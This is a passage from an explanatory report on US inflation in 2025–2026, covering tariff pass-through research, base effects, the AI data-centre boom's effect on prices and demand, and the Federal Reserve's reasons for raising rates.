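*TPC Tariff Tracker* (McClelland and Wong, 2026) records that some duties from 2018 also remain and that Trump banned certain Canadian products in September.

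The forced-labour duties reach less trade than their description suggests. Fritz (2026), in *The US tariff level barely moves as Section 122 lapses*, calculated that 65 percent of the imports they nominally cover are exempt and only 17 percent pay the full rate. (He left out China and Brazil, which have other duties of their own.)

*The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) estimates that the average tariff rose from about 3 percent in January 2025 to a peak of 16 percent that September. On York and Durante's slightly different measure, it was 14.9 percent just before the Supreme Court ruling, 10.8 percent under the surcharge and 11.7 percent after the summer's new duties. By autumn 2026 the average was about a fifth lower than before the ruling, but still several times its level in early 2025.

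News reports often give a much lower figure. Business Today's *US Effective Tariff Rate Falls To 7.4% On Latest Tariffs* (2026), for example, cites the rating agency Fitch's calculation of 7.4 percent for July. This is the effective rate, which is the duties importers pay divided by the value of everything they import. It falls when importers switch to countries or products with lower tariffs, even if the tariffs themselves don't change. The AI buildout probably lowers it too, because companies are buying a lot of lightly taxed computing equipment from abroad.

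### How do economists measure the effect on shop prices?

To isolate the effect of tariffs on prices, economists compare heavily tariffed products with products that tariffs hardly affect. Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez (2025), in *Tracking the Short-Run Price Impact of U.S. Tariffs*, followed the daily online prices of about 359,000 products at five large US retailers. By October 2025, imported goods cost 6.2 percent more than their earlier trend implied, and domestic goods 3.6 percent more. The few imports exempt from tariffs hardly changed in price, which is good evidence that tariffs caused the rise.

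Prices of American-made goods that competed with taxed imports closely followed the prices of those imports, presumably because American producers no longer had to match a low foreign price. Cavallo and colleagues estimate that tariffs had added 0.76 percentage points to the CPI in total.

*The Slow Climb* (Hacıoğlu-Hoke, Malladi and Feler, 2026) used purchase records from up to 200,000 households. Chinese goods cost about the same in early 2025 as a year before, but their prices then rose month by month until they were 8.5 percent higher in December. The rise was gradual because retailers had old stock to sell first, and many didn't know whether the tariffs would last. The products that could be traced to a country were mainly groceries and toiletries, so the figures are a poor guide to the prices of cars or furniture.

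Minton, Ray and Somale (2026), in *Detecting Tariff Effects on Consumer Prices in Real Time*, worked with the PCE index itself. For each kind of core good, they calculated how much the price would rise if sellers added every dollar of tariff to it and nothing more:

predicted price rise = increase in tariff × taxed imports' share of the retail price

If imports from China account for 30 percent of what shoppers pay for toys, and the tariff on them rises by 20 percentage points, toy prices should rise by 6 percent. Minton and colleagues found that prices had risen most for the goods with the largest predicted increases. About half of the predicted price increase came within three months of a tariff rising, and all of it within seven. By February 2026, the 2025 tariffs had raised core goods prices by 3.1 percent and core prices overall by 0.8 percent.

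Minton and colleagues describe this as full pass-through, whereas Cavallo and colleagues found pass-through of only 24 percent. Most of the difference comes from how they define pass-through. Cavallo and colleagues divide the percentage rise in the retail price by the tariff rate. Suppose a lamp costs the importer $10 and sells for $27, the average ratio for taxed goods. A 20 percent tariff costs the importer $2. If the lamp now sells for $29, the shopper pays the whole tariff, but the price has risen by only 7.4 percent, which is 37 percent of the tariff rate. So if sellers passed on the whole cost, Cavallo's definition would give 37 percent, and the 24 percent found is about two-thirds of that.

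Amiti and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent tariff on all imports raises consumer goods prices by 2.6 percent within a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 4.4 percent. Higher prices for imported products account for 1.7 percentage points of that increase. The rest comes from US manufacturers, who raise their prices because they pay more for imported parts and face less foreign competition. Import prices respond almost immediately, but US manufacturers' prices take nine to twelve months to respond fully.

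Comparing goods with one another can't detect effects that tariffs have on all goods at once. Households that pay more for taxed products have less to spend on everything else, which may hold other prices down. When Minton and colleagues stopped controlling for price changes common to all goods, their estimate fell from 0.8 percent to 0.4 percent. But the lower estimate could also be wrong, because it would include the effect of anything else that held down goods prices in 2025.

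Stephen Miran questioned whether tariffs had caused the rise in goods inflation. In a December 2025 speech (Federal Reserve, 2025), he pointed out that core goods inflation in the CPI had begun to pick up in mid-2024, before the tariffs. This is a fair objection to arguments based only on timing. It is weaker against studies that compare products, because something other than tariffs would have to explain why prices rose most for the heavily taxed ones.

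### Why does the effect on inflation end if the tariff doesn't?

Suppose a product's price would stay at $100 without a tariff. After the tariff, the seller raises the price by 50 cents a month for six months, a total of 3 percent, and then keeps it at $103.

| Months after the tariff | Price | Price a year earlier | 12-month rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $100.00 | 0% |
| 3 | $101.50 | $100.00 | 1.5% |
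| 6 | $103.00 | $100.00 | 3.0% |
| 12 | $103.00 | $100.00 | 3.0% |
| 15 | $103.00 | $101.50 | 1.5% |
| 18 | $103.00 | $103.00 | 0% |

The rate stays at 3 percent for six months after the price has stopped rising. It then falls because the current price is compared with the price a year earlier, which includes more and more of the increase. Economists call this a base effect. After 18 months the tariff adds nothing to inflation, although the buyer still pays $3 more.

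Officials who forecast that the tariff effect would fade were mostly relying on this arithmetic, which works even if no one cuts prices.

### AI's share can grow without any new price rises

The same arithmetic applies to technology prices, which began to jump in November 2025, several months after most of the tariff increases. In an invented example, tariffs raise core goods prices by 3 percentage points in equal monthly steps from May to October 2025, the AI buildout raises them by 1.5 points from November 2025 to April 2026, and nothing else changes.

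| 12 months to | Tariffs' contribution | AI's contribution | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3.0 points | 0 | 0% |
| January 2026 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 20% |
| April 2026 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 33% |
| July 2026 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| September 2026 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| October 2026 | 0 | 1.5 | 100% |
| January 2027 | 0 | 0.75 | 100% |
| April 2027 | 0 | 0 | – |

Between April and October 2026, AI's share of the combined AI and tariff contribution to the 12-month inflation rate goes from a third to the whole, even though technology prices don't rise in those months. Saying that AI had "replaced" tariffs would be correct about the 12-month rate in October but misleading about the prices shoppers pay, which tariffs have raised by twice as much as AI throughout. By April 2027, AI's contribution to the 12-month rate is gone too.

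Several officials in the September minutes thought that AI's effect was growing, not just its share. AI's effect on 12-month inflation could also grow without new price rises, because many technology products used to get cheaper. Suppose a gadget's price falls by half a percent a month until October 2025, rises by 10 percent over the next six months and then stays flat. Its 12-month rate is about 7 percent in April 2026, because the comparison still includes six months of falling prices, and 10 percent by October. This base effect was probably only part of what officials saw, because there were also new price increases, such as on MacBooks in June and Xboxes in August.

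### Had the tariff effect really waned by September?

Most of the research supports the officials who thought the effect of tariffs would fade. In *Effects of realized tariff changes on PCE prices peaked*, a Dallas Fed analysis from May 2026, Mau and Smith use the duties importers actually paid to estimate that tariffs added about 0.8 percentage points to core PCE inflation in the 12 months to March, and that the effect had peaked in February. The St. Louis Fed's *Tariff Effects on Inflation Stabilize in Recent Months* (2026) also found that pressure from tariffs moderated in the first half of the year.

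Tariffs had also fallen, with the largest drop coming from the Supreme Court's ruling, but whether that lowered prices depends on sellers. The government has been refunding the illegal duties to importers, and from May 2026 it was paying back more than it collected, according to York and Durante. Importers don't have to share the refunds with their customers.

The Minneapolis Fed's economists reached a similar figure for the summer using a different method. Mehrotra and Waugh (2026) found in *Tariffs can’t explain rising goods inflation* that the goods with the largest predicted tariff effects were not the ones whose prices had risen unusually fast. They published this on 8 April, the same day Minton and colleagues attributed all of the unusual inflation in core goods to tariffs.

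By August, with data through July, Mehrotra and Waugh had changed their assessment. Prices of heavily tariffed goods were now rising faster than usual, especially for clothing and footwear, where 12-month inflation had risen from 0.3 percent in December to 3.5 percent. In their new analysis for the Minneapolis Fed, they estimated that tariffs were adding 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to core PCE inflation.

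| Study | Period | Estimated effect of tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cavallo and colleagues | To October 2025 | 0.76 points on the CPI |
| Minton and colleagues | To February 2026 | 0.8 points on core PCE prices, or 0.4 by the alternative method |
| Amiti and colleagues | 12 months to February 2026 | 2.2 points on consumer goods in the CPI |
| Mau and Smith | 12 months to March 2026 | 0.8 points on core PCE inflation |
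| Minneapolis Fed | 12 months to July 2026 | 0.2–0.4 points on core PCE inflation |

The table's summer estimates of the tariff effect are lower than its spring estimates by half or more, but the studies use different methods, so the difference may not reflect a real decline. By the Minneapolis Fed's method, the effect had grown since December.

Electronics may explain part of the disagreement. Mehrotra and Waugh left out video and information-processing equipment, reasoning that tariffs on it were low and AI was the main reason for its price rises. Minton and colleagues included it, and some of this equipment was among the goods with the largest predicted tariff effects, at about 8 percent. If the memory shortage was already raising computer prices by February, their method would have attributed some of AI's effect to tariffs. Software would have had the opposite effect, because its prices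 were surging even though tariffs hardly affected it. It isn't clear which error was larger.

Core goods inflation was 2.3 percent in both the 12 months to February and the 12 months to July. Minton and colleagues estimate that tariffs contributed 3.1 points in February. The Minneapolis Fed's estimate for July, converted from core to core goods inflation, is between 1 and 1.6 points. If both estimates are right, other causes added 1.5 to 2 points more in July than in February, which fits the officials' September account well.

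The Minneapolis Fed's main possible explanation is the equipment it left out, whose prices rose by 12.2 percent in the year to July. Before the pandemic, those prices had been falling by 6.5 percent a year. The change from falling to rising prices added about 0.4 percentage points to core inflation, at least as much as tariffs did, though about a third of that came from prices no longer falling. Even without any tariff effect, core inflation would have been about 1 percentage point above the Fed's goal.

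### What could keep tariffs in the inflation figures?

Some of the effect of the 2025 tariffs may not have reached consumer prices yet. The country-by-country rates took effect in August 2025. If US manufacturers take up to a year to respond, as Amiti and colleagues found, some were still raising prices in the summer of 2026, and those increases will stay in the 12-month inflation rate until the summer of 2027. New car prices had risen little by July despite heavy tariffs, according to the Minneapolis Fed, which also cites a New York Fed survey in which firms planned further tariff-related price increases.

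On 25 November 2026, the administration also proposed new tariffs of 15 to 35 percent on goods from China, the European Union, Taiwan and 11 other countries, which it accuses of producing too much. The tariffs could cover about three-fifths of US imports and would probably start in February or March 2027, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026).

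Rainey (2026) reports in *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries* that York expected the plan to raise the average tariff from 12 percent to above 14 percent, close to its level before the Supreme Court ruling. Goldman Sachs expects the effective rate to rise by 1.4 percentage points, according to Caixin's *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026). By Amiti and colleagues' estimate, an increase of that size would raise consumer goods prices by about 0.4 percent over a year and add a little over 0.1 percentage points to CPI inflation. This small addition would come just as the older increases were dropping out.

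Pringle (2026), in *The White House announced a raft of new tariffs*, quotes the portfolio manager Bradford Smith, who said the new tariffs would make the Fed's job harder while it waited for the "lapping" of the old ones, the point when the 12-month comparison no longer includes them. The courts could still lower tariffs. American Action Forum's *The Shipment* describes grounds for challenging the forced-labour duties, including that the administration investigated 60 economies at once and has openly called the duties a replacement for the illegal ones.

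For electronics, the tariff effect is hard to separate from the AI effect. The administration added duties on some semiconductors around the start of 2026, but its November plan would exempt chips and other high-tech goods from Taiwan and South Korea, which AI data centres need. Where duty does apply, it is a percentage of the device's value, so more expensive memory also raises the tariff bill. If a $600 laptop faces a 10 percent duty, the importer owes $60. If memory costs push the import price to $700, the duty rises to $70. The extra $10 results from both the tariff and the higher memory costs, so it can't be assigned to just one of them.

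### How did the Iran war make goods dearer?

The war began in late February 2026, just as the tariff effect was peaking. Central Banking's *Tariff-induced inflation pressure begins to recede in US* reports that by August, St. Louis Fed economists had found that energy was adding more to inflation above the 2 percent goal than before the war, while tariffs were adding less.

Core goods exclude petrol and heating oil, but their prices still reflect the cost of the fuel that firms use to make and move them. Trucks run on diesel, and manufacturers make plastics and synthetic fabrics from oil and gas. If diesel accounts for $15 of the price of a $1,000 sofa, a 50 percent rise in diesel prices adds $7.50 to the cost of supplying it, an increase of less than 1 percent. But almost everything in a shop arrives by truck, so higher diesel prices affect most goods, whereas higher memory prices mainly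 affect electronics.

Freight costs can stay high after crude oil becomes cheaper. Employ America (2026), a research group, noted that crude had fallen to between $70 and $80 a barrel after a memorandum with Iran, but the gap between crude prices and those of petrol, diesel and jet fuel remained unusually wide. It thought the prices of those fuels might take several more months to return to normal. Later in the summer, Schwab's *Inflation Monitor* said that oil prices were still unusually volatile and that firms' costs were higher than a year earlier.

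Even so, the war probably explains less of the rise in core goods prices than tariffs or AI do. The rise began in November 2025, more than three months before the war. In May 2026, core goods prices fell slightly even though fuel had been expensive for some time. Their annualised three-month rate of increase dropped to about 1.7 percent, from between 5 and 6.5 percent earlier in the spring. However, higher freight and material costs may have taken longer than that to affect retail prices.

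The first price rises from the war will drop out of the 12-month rate in March 2027, about when the newly proposed tariffs would start to add to it.

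## Why did officials who all voted to raise rates disagree about the reason?

All 19 participants supported the quarter-point rise in September 2026, but the minutes give at least four reasons for it. Officials disagreed about the cause of inflation. Some saw a run of supply shocks that might spread, while others saw total spending growing faster than the economy's capacity. A small rise made sense on either view, so the disagreement mattered less for the September vote than for how far rates should go afterwards.

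### How did a divided committee come to agree?

In June, officials had disagreed about the direction of rates. Rugaber reported that half of the 18 who submitted forecasts favoured a higher rate by the end of the year, and half favoured the same rate or a lower one. Warsh submitted no forecast because he thinks forecasts can lock policymakers into a plan. In July, most participants still expected inflation to fall over the rest of the year as the effects of tariffs and energy faded, according to PBS's *Many Fed officials think higher rates will be needed*.

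By September, energy prices had risen again and core inflation had not fallen. Unemployment was down to 4.1 percent, 0.3 percentage points below its average in late 2025. Officials now considered the risks to employment roughly balanced, so concern about jobs no longer kept them from raising rates.

The new range was 3.75 to 4 percent. Most participants thought another rise would probably be appropriate by the end of the year, and a majority expected that one to be the last. They forecast that rates would then stay level until slow cuts began in 2028, according to MarketWatch's *Fed's minutes show no appetite for a series of interest-rate hikes* (2026). Traders expected more rises, with market prices in early October implying three further quarter-point increases by June 2027, which would take the range to between 4.5 and 4.75 percent.

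### Four reasons for one decision

| Reason for the rise | How many officials gave it | What would justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance against inflation that stays too high | "Many" | The risk recedes |
| Keeping energy and other shocks from spreading | "Some" or "a couple" | Other prices stay calm |
| A central forecast that already requires higher rates | "Some" | The forecast improves |
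| A higher neutral rate | "A couple" | Rates catch up with neutral |

The conditions in the last column follow from each argument and aren't listed in the minutes. Press accounts differ on how many officials held the view in the second row. Reuters attributes the concern about spreading shocks to "some participants". *Fed Minutes Reveal AI Boom Is Becoming a Monetary-Policy Problem* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, attributes a very similar argument, which names AI-related demand alongside energy, to "a couple".

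"Many" probably means fewer than half of the 19 officials, so none of the four reasons seems to have had a recorded majority. An official could, however, have given more than one reason.

Someone who supports a rise as insurance may think it will probably turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unneeded rise does 1 unit of harm, while failing to raise rates when inflation is going to persist does 5. An official who sees a 30 percent chance of persistent inflation compares two expected costs:

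- raising rates: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
- waiting: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5

Raising rates is the better choice, even though this official thinks inflation will probably fall without it. A colleague who sees an 80 percent chance that inflation won't fall without a rise also votes for one. Suppose better data then lower both estimates by 20 points. At 10 percent, the expected loss is 0.5 from waiting and 0.9 from raising rates, so the first official wants to stop, while the second, at 60 percent, still wants to continue.

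The bank Barclays drew the same distinction from the September minutes, 李 reports. If the rises are insurance against risks, the Fed can stop as soon as those risks ease, but if the central forecast requires them, rates will have to rise further. Barclays also saw the rises as the reverse of the Fed's earlier rate cuts, when officials acted early because they worried more about jobs than inflation.

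### When do central banks look through a price rise?

Looking through a price rise means leaving interest rates alone because the cause should soon pass. Higher rates often take a year or more to have their full effect on prices, and by then a one-off jump has dropped out of the 12-month inflation rate. Higher rates also don't produce more oil or memory chips. They work by reducing spending and hiring, which would add to the harm a supply shock has already done.

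Excess demand, by contrast, tends to keep prices rising until spending slows or capacity catches up. It occurs when households, firms and the government together try to buy more than the economy can produce. Higher interest rates reduce it by making borrowing more expensive and saving more attractive.

The AI buildout is hard to classify because it can be both a supply shock and a demand shock. Data-centre operators have outbid laptop makers for memory chips, so laptop makers face higher prices and fewer chips, as they would after a factory fire. But this shortage began with demand in one industry. It becomes a problem of total demand only if AI spending adds to other spending instead of displacing it. At a meeting in Thailand in October, Warsh called AI investment a shock to both prices and demand, according to *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora,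 2026).

### The case for patience

If AI's price effect is narrow and close to its peak, further rate rises would come too late to do much about it. Goldman Sachs economists, in a note Almazora quotes, estimate that AI was adding about 0.45 percentage points to core PCE inflation in the autumn. Roughly half of that was a genuine price effect and the rest was due to measurement. They expect the total to peak at 0.5 points at the end of 2026 and fall to 0.1 by the end of 2027. On that forecast, most of the effect would disappear within about a year of a December rate rise, whatever the Fed did.

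Research by the Fed's own economists also points to a fairly narrow effect. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that prices had risen in the industries that supply data centres directly, such as memory chips. They completed most of the work in June, so it can't rule out a spread to other industries in the autumn.

Labour costs did not suggest overheating either. According to the Federal Reserve minutes, employers' costs per worker rose 3.3 percent in the year to June, a smaller increase than the year before. Luke Tilley, chief economist at the investment firm Wilmington Trust, told MarketWatch in October that "there is no consumer-driven inflation going on here". He thought the Fed had finished raising rates and would have to cut them in 2027.

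For a few weeks the price data seemed to support him. After the BEA's revision at the end of September, Barclays calculated that core inflation over the latest three months was close to an annualised 2 percent. But Rugaber reports that by mid-November Waller put the three-month rate at about 3.5 percent. Officials who had voted to raise rates as insurance in September could reasonably have changed their minds twice by then.

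### The case that the economy was overheating

Austan Goolsbee, the Chicago Fed president, who had no vote in 2026, made this case most directly. "This is starting to feel like aggregate overheating," he said in an October interview that Almazora quotes. He said prices were rising well beyond data-centre components and adjacent industries. Businesses in his district told him they were competing with data centres for "the same electricians, the same components, the same land". He argued that supply shocks usually fade by themselves, but overheated demand is hard to get rid of once it starts.

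His example of electricians shows how the pressure could spread. If data-centre builders hire many of the electricians in an area, a hospital or a shopping centre there has to pay more for wiring, though neither buys any AI equipment. But this is a shortage in one trade. Overheating across the whole economy should also show up in wages generally, but by August they were rising more slowly than a year before.

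Spending data give the argument more support. The Federal Reserve staff noted that combined consumer spending and private fixed investment had picked up notably in the first half of 2026 and were growing faster than GDP, the total value of what the country produces. When Americans' spending outpaces American production, the difference has to come from imports, inventories or output that would otherwise have been exported.

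Several officials took a similar view in public. Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, said she wanted to pull growth back "a little bit" to reduce its pressure on prices. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in a speech on 13 November that investment demand was already adding pressure on resources and prices, and that AI would raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually". On 19 November he again linked spending on data centres and computing equipment to demand and inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026), relaying a Reuters report.

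Warsh said at his September press conference that prices were rising more than 3 percent in too many categories. That is consistent with both overheating and a run of separate shocks.

### Why repeated shocks make waiting riskier

An official can reject the overheating argument and still want higher rates. Suppose inflation would normally be 2 percent, but each year a different shock adds 1.5 percentage points and then fades. It is sensible not to raise rates in response to any one of these shocks. But after five years of 3.5 percent inflation, prices are about 7.6 percent higher than they would have been at 2 percent, and firms have little reason to plan for 2 percent inflation in the sixth year.

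The Fed was in roughly this position in 2026. Rugaber noted in July that inflation had been above the Fed's goal for more than five years. According to Bureaucracy Times, some participants worried in September that the longer inflation stayed above the goal, the more likely it was to affect expectations, wages and price decisions. Waller thought this had already started. He said in November that businesses believed their customers could handle price increases of about 3 percent, and called this "the kind of psychology I think we need to start breaking".

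The AI shock may also last longer than most. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a Minneapolis Fed article (Horwich, 2026), the economist Alisdair McKay contrasts it with a one-time tariff increase or the war in Iran. Data-centre investment could run into trillions of dollars and go on for years, and a central bank can't easily wait out a shock that long. McKay's view conflicts with Goldman's forecast, but it depends on investment spending, while the forecast depends on memory prices. Spending can stay high for years even if memory prices stop rising. AI would then no longer add much to inflation through laptop prices, but it could still add to total demand.

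The Federal Reserve minutes report that market prices and surveys still showed longer-term inflation expectations in line with the 2 percent goal. This weakens the argument from repeated shocks, but supporters of raising rates as insurance would answer that the Fed should act before those measures rise. Once people expect 3 percent inflation, getting back to 2 percent probably requires much higher rates.

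### How much has AI added to total demand?

AI investment looks large enough to overheat the economy. Capital spending by the five largest investors is on course to rise from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027, and McKay compares that with total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 65 percent of US growth over the past three quarters to AI investment. Slok added that the true share was probably somewhat smaller because his figure doesn't subtract imported equipment.

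Subtracting imports makes AI investment's contribution to GDP much smaller. GDP counts only what a country produces itself. When an American company buys a $30,000 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, imports rise by $30,000, and GDP does not change. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a typical mid-sized AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If all that equipment came from abroad, only about $2.7 billion would go to American buildings, power systems and labour.

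Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, put the whole boom through FRB/US, the large model of the economy that the Fed uses. The economist compared the actual economy with a simulated one that had no AI boom:

| Simulated effect of the AI boom | GDP |
|---|---|
| Data-centre buildout alone | about +0.3% |
| Buildout and the related stock market boom | about +0.6% |

The two together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Even on the high assumption that each point off the unemployment rate adds half a point to inflation, the extra demand would have added only about 0.15 points. That is much less than the 1.3 points by which core inflation exceeded the Fed's goal in October, and less than Goldman's estimate of AI's genuine effect on prices, which comes mostly from computers and memory.

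The simulation suggests that AI raised prices more by making particular products scarce than by overheating the whole economy. Furman warns that this is only one model. A model may also underestimate the effect of extra demand when few workers are idle to begin with, which is how the Fed saw the American economy in 2026.

When stock prices rise, shareholders feel richer and spend more. McKay estimates that they spend about 3 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth, adding consumption equal to between 0.5 and 1 percent of GDP each year. Furman's estimate for the stock market is lower, at about 0.3 percent of GDP. But McKay's figure counts the rise in all large-company shares since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, not just the part due to AI, and some of the extra spending goes to imports.

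The Minneapolis Fed found that the total effect was also small because some AI investment replaced housing investment. Horwich reports that private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018 because housing investment has shrunk while AI investment has grown. Data centres and houses compete for building materials and finance.

However, this offset is weak evidence for leaving rates alone, because high interest rates are one reason housing is weak. If the Fed cut rates and home building recovered while AI spending kept growing, total investment would jump. Furman makes a similar point about the whole economy. When extra demand arrives at full employment, a central bank doing its job raises rates, and home building falls. AI's effect on total demand may look small partly because the Fed's rates have held down other spending.

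### How AI borrowing affects interest rates

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should exceed the cash from their businesses for the first time in 2026. They are therefore relying more on bonds, leases and private loans.

Investors who lend to a hyperscaler have less money left for US government bonds, called Treasuries, so the government may have to offer a higher yield to attract buyers. Mortgage rates tend to follow Treasury yields, so hyperscalers' borrowing to build data centres can make mortgages more expensive.

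Yields on two- to ten-year Treasuries rose by about 0.35 percentage points between the July and September meetings. The Federal Reserve minutes attribute part of the rise to strong economic data and expectations of a higher policy rate. Market commentators also cited competition for capital from AI borrowing, geopolitics and uncertainty about the Treasury's bond buyback programme. No one has published an estimate of AI's share of the rise. However, the hyperscalers' own debt showed signs of strain, with investors demanding wide spreads (extra yield over Treasuries) because the companies were issuing so many long-term bonds.

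The Fed should interpret higher yields differently depending on their cause. If AI borrowing raises mortgage rates, it restrains home buyers without any action by the Fed, which is a reason for the Fed to do less. But most officials thought in September that overall financial conditions were still supporting growth, according to 李.

But higher yields may also be a sign that the neutral rate has risen. The neutral rate is the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, and nobody can observe it directly. Suppose it was 3 percent before the AI boom. A policy rate of 3.9 percent would then be 0.9 points above neutral, which slows the economy. If strong demand for investment funds has lifted the neutral rate to 3.6 percent, the same policy rate is only 0.3 points above neutral and slows the economy less. The Fed would have to raise rates to restrain the economy as much as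 it thought it already was.

Only "a couple" of participants gave this reason in September. Cristina Arellano, another economist at the Minneapolis Fed, offers a reason for caution. In standard theory, the neutral rate depends mainly on how fast consumption grows, and technology makes up about 15 percent of US output but only 7 percent of consumption. She still thinks AI is pushing the neutral rate up in the short and medium run.

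A simpler argument for the rise needs no estimate of the neutral rate. The real cost of borrowing is roughly the interest rate minus inflation. Before the September meeting, the policy rate of 3.6 percent was 0.8 points above core inflation in November 2025 (2.8 percent), but only 0.2 points above the staff's August estimate (3.4 percent). By this measure, rising inflation had loosened policy by about 0.6 points, and the September rate rise reversed less than half of that.

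### Can higher rates slow the AI boom?

Lichtenberg quotes Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, as saying that AI demand is "largely beyond the Fed's reach", as oil prices are. He thinks that to offset both, the Fed would have to create "near-recessionary conditions" for those who do respond to interest rates, such as home buyers, people with car loans and small businesses.

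He appears to be right about the hyperscalers. If they borrowed a hypothetical $200 billion, an extra quarter point of interest would cost them $500 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of their planned spending for 2026. A company that fears falling behind in AI is unlikely to cancel a data centre to save so little.

Donovan's argument is weaker for the part of the AI boom that comes through the stock market. In Furman's simulation, that part made up about half of AI's effect on GDP, and share prices tend to respond to interest rates. Almazora reports that Hammack expected higher rates to reduce stock market gains and slow activity outside AI. So the Fed can probably reduce spending by people who have grown richer on AI shares, even if it can't stop Microsoft from buying chips.

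In the FRB/US model, a collapse of the AI boom has roughly the opposite effect of its growth, but the effect comes faster. If share prices fell sharply in 2027, the Fed might turn out to have raised rates shortly before a downturn.

Almazora reports that Warsh thinks the Fed can bring inflation down to its goal without hurting the job market. Charles Evans, a former president of the Chicago Fed, replied that this deserved more explanation. Warsh's view is easier to believe if inflation comes from fading shocks than if it comes from an overheating economy, because higher rates reduce excess demand partly by slowing hiring.

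### The October pause and the December meeting

The committee left rates unchanged on 28 October, six weeks after its unanimous vote to raise them. "Some" participants had favoured another rise, and two voters, Hammack and Governor Lisa Cook, dissented because they wanted one.

Investors had expected the pause for weeks, although its timing, six days before the midterm elections, could make it look political. Reports on jobs and inflation had come in weaker than forecast after the September meeting, and John Williams, the president of the New York Fed, had said there was no need for urgency. Officials who see rate rises as insurance should pause when the data weaken. The mid-October consumer price report then showed core CPI inflation at 2.6 percent, above the 2.5 percent economists had forecast, which may help explain why a few participants thought the decision was close.

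President Trump repeatedly criticised Powell for not cutting rates quickly enough, and appointed Warsh to replace him. Under Warsh, the Fed then raised rates for the first time in three years. Powell, who is still a governor, voted for the increase, as did Cook, whom Trump has tried to fire. Rugaber reports that the Supreme Court ruled in June that Cook could stay in her post while the case continues.

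The October minutes show that the committee was more inclined to raise rates than its vote suggested. "Almost all" participants thought further rises would probably be appropriate. "Many" observed that demand from the AI buildout was still straining supply and raising the prices of consumer technology, and several thought price pressures were spreading "beyond industries directly affected by data center construction". Goolsbee may have been one of them, since he had said much the same publicly two weeks before the meeting.

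By 18 November, traders saw about a 96 percent chance of a quarter-point rise at the meeting on 8–9 December, according to Lichtenberg, and the remaining bets were on half a point. Waller leaned towards a quarter point but said that half a point "should be considered" if inflation was high, because a smaller move could damage the Fed's credibility. One other official had raised the same possibility in October. Waller also thought that several more rises might be needed, more than the two that many economists were forecasting. In September, most of the committee had expected to need just one.

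## Will AI lower inflation later, and how soon?

AI could lower inflation if it lets firms produce more at lower cost, and Kevin Warsh used that argument to call for lower interest rates before he became Fed chair. The benefit will probably come too late to lower inflation in 2026. US productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but it sped up before most firms had adopted AI. Economists surveyed in the spring of 2026 didn't expect notable gains from AI in most sectors for another two years.

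### What did Warsh argue?

Productivity here means output per hour of work. If an employer pays 3.5 percent more per hour than a year ago and workers produce 1.5 percent more per hour, the labour cost of each unit of output rises by about 2 percent. If productivity grows by 3 percent instead, that cost rises by only about 0.5 percent, and the firm can give the same pay rise with a much smaller price increase.

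Warsh expected AI to lower inflation across the economy. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* reports that he called it a "significant disinflationary force" in a *Wall Street Journal* article in late 2025. Market Realist's *Trump believes AI can recreate the 1990s economic boom* reports that he predicted "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" in an interview around the turn of the year.

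He also thought the Fed shouldn't wait for proof, because official statistics can miss the early stages of a productivity boom. Policymakers would "have to make a bet", he said in remarks quoted in Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates*. But in May, Jai Kedia of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (2026) that treating AI as certain to lower inflation could lead to premature rate cuts.

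Warsh became more guarded as chair. In July he avoided senators' questions about AI's effect on inflation, according to ABC News' *Fed chair Warsh sidesteps Senate questions on inflation, AI, contact with Trump* (2026). In his August speech at the Jackson Hole conference, *In Our Time* (2026), he recast his earlier prediction as a question, asking whether AI would cause a significant and lasting rise in productivity, "and if so, when?" He had set up a task force to study this, but said its recommendations would not affect current rate decisions. Less than three weeks later he voted to raise rates, so the premature cuts that Kedia feared had not happened.

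In November Warsh opened the task force's conference in San Francisco. He said AI might "supercharge idea generation" and so keep growth well above its long-run average. Rugaber (2026) pointed out in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* that Warsh did not mention inflation. Warsh spent more time than before on the risks, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices if AI investment earns less than investors expect.

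Warsh may still believe that AI will lower inflation in the long run. In *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, the columnist Levin (2026) calls this theory a long-run bet, made while AI is clearly adding to inflation.

### Did a technology boom lower inflation in the 1990s?

Warsh's main precedent is the internet boom under Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006. In an interview quoted by Crypto News Navigator, Warsh said Greenspan relied on "anecdotes and rather esoteric data" to conclude that rates didn't need to rise. Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* describes how he combined reports of equipment orders with scattered figures on productivity at individual firms.

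The broad facts support Warsh. Productivity growth roughly doubled after 1995, to nearly 3 percent a year, and unemployment fell without an early surge in inflation. The table shows the government's annual averages for consumer price inflation and unemployment, along with the Fed's target rate at the end of each year.

| Year | Fed's rate | CPI inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
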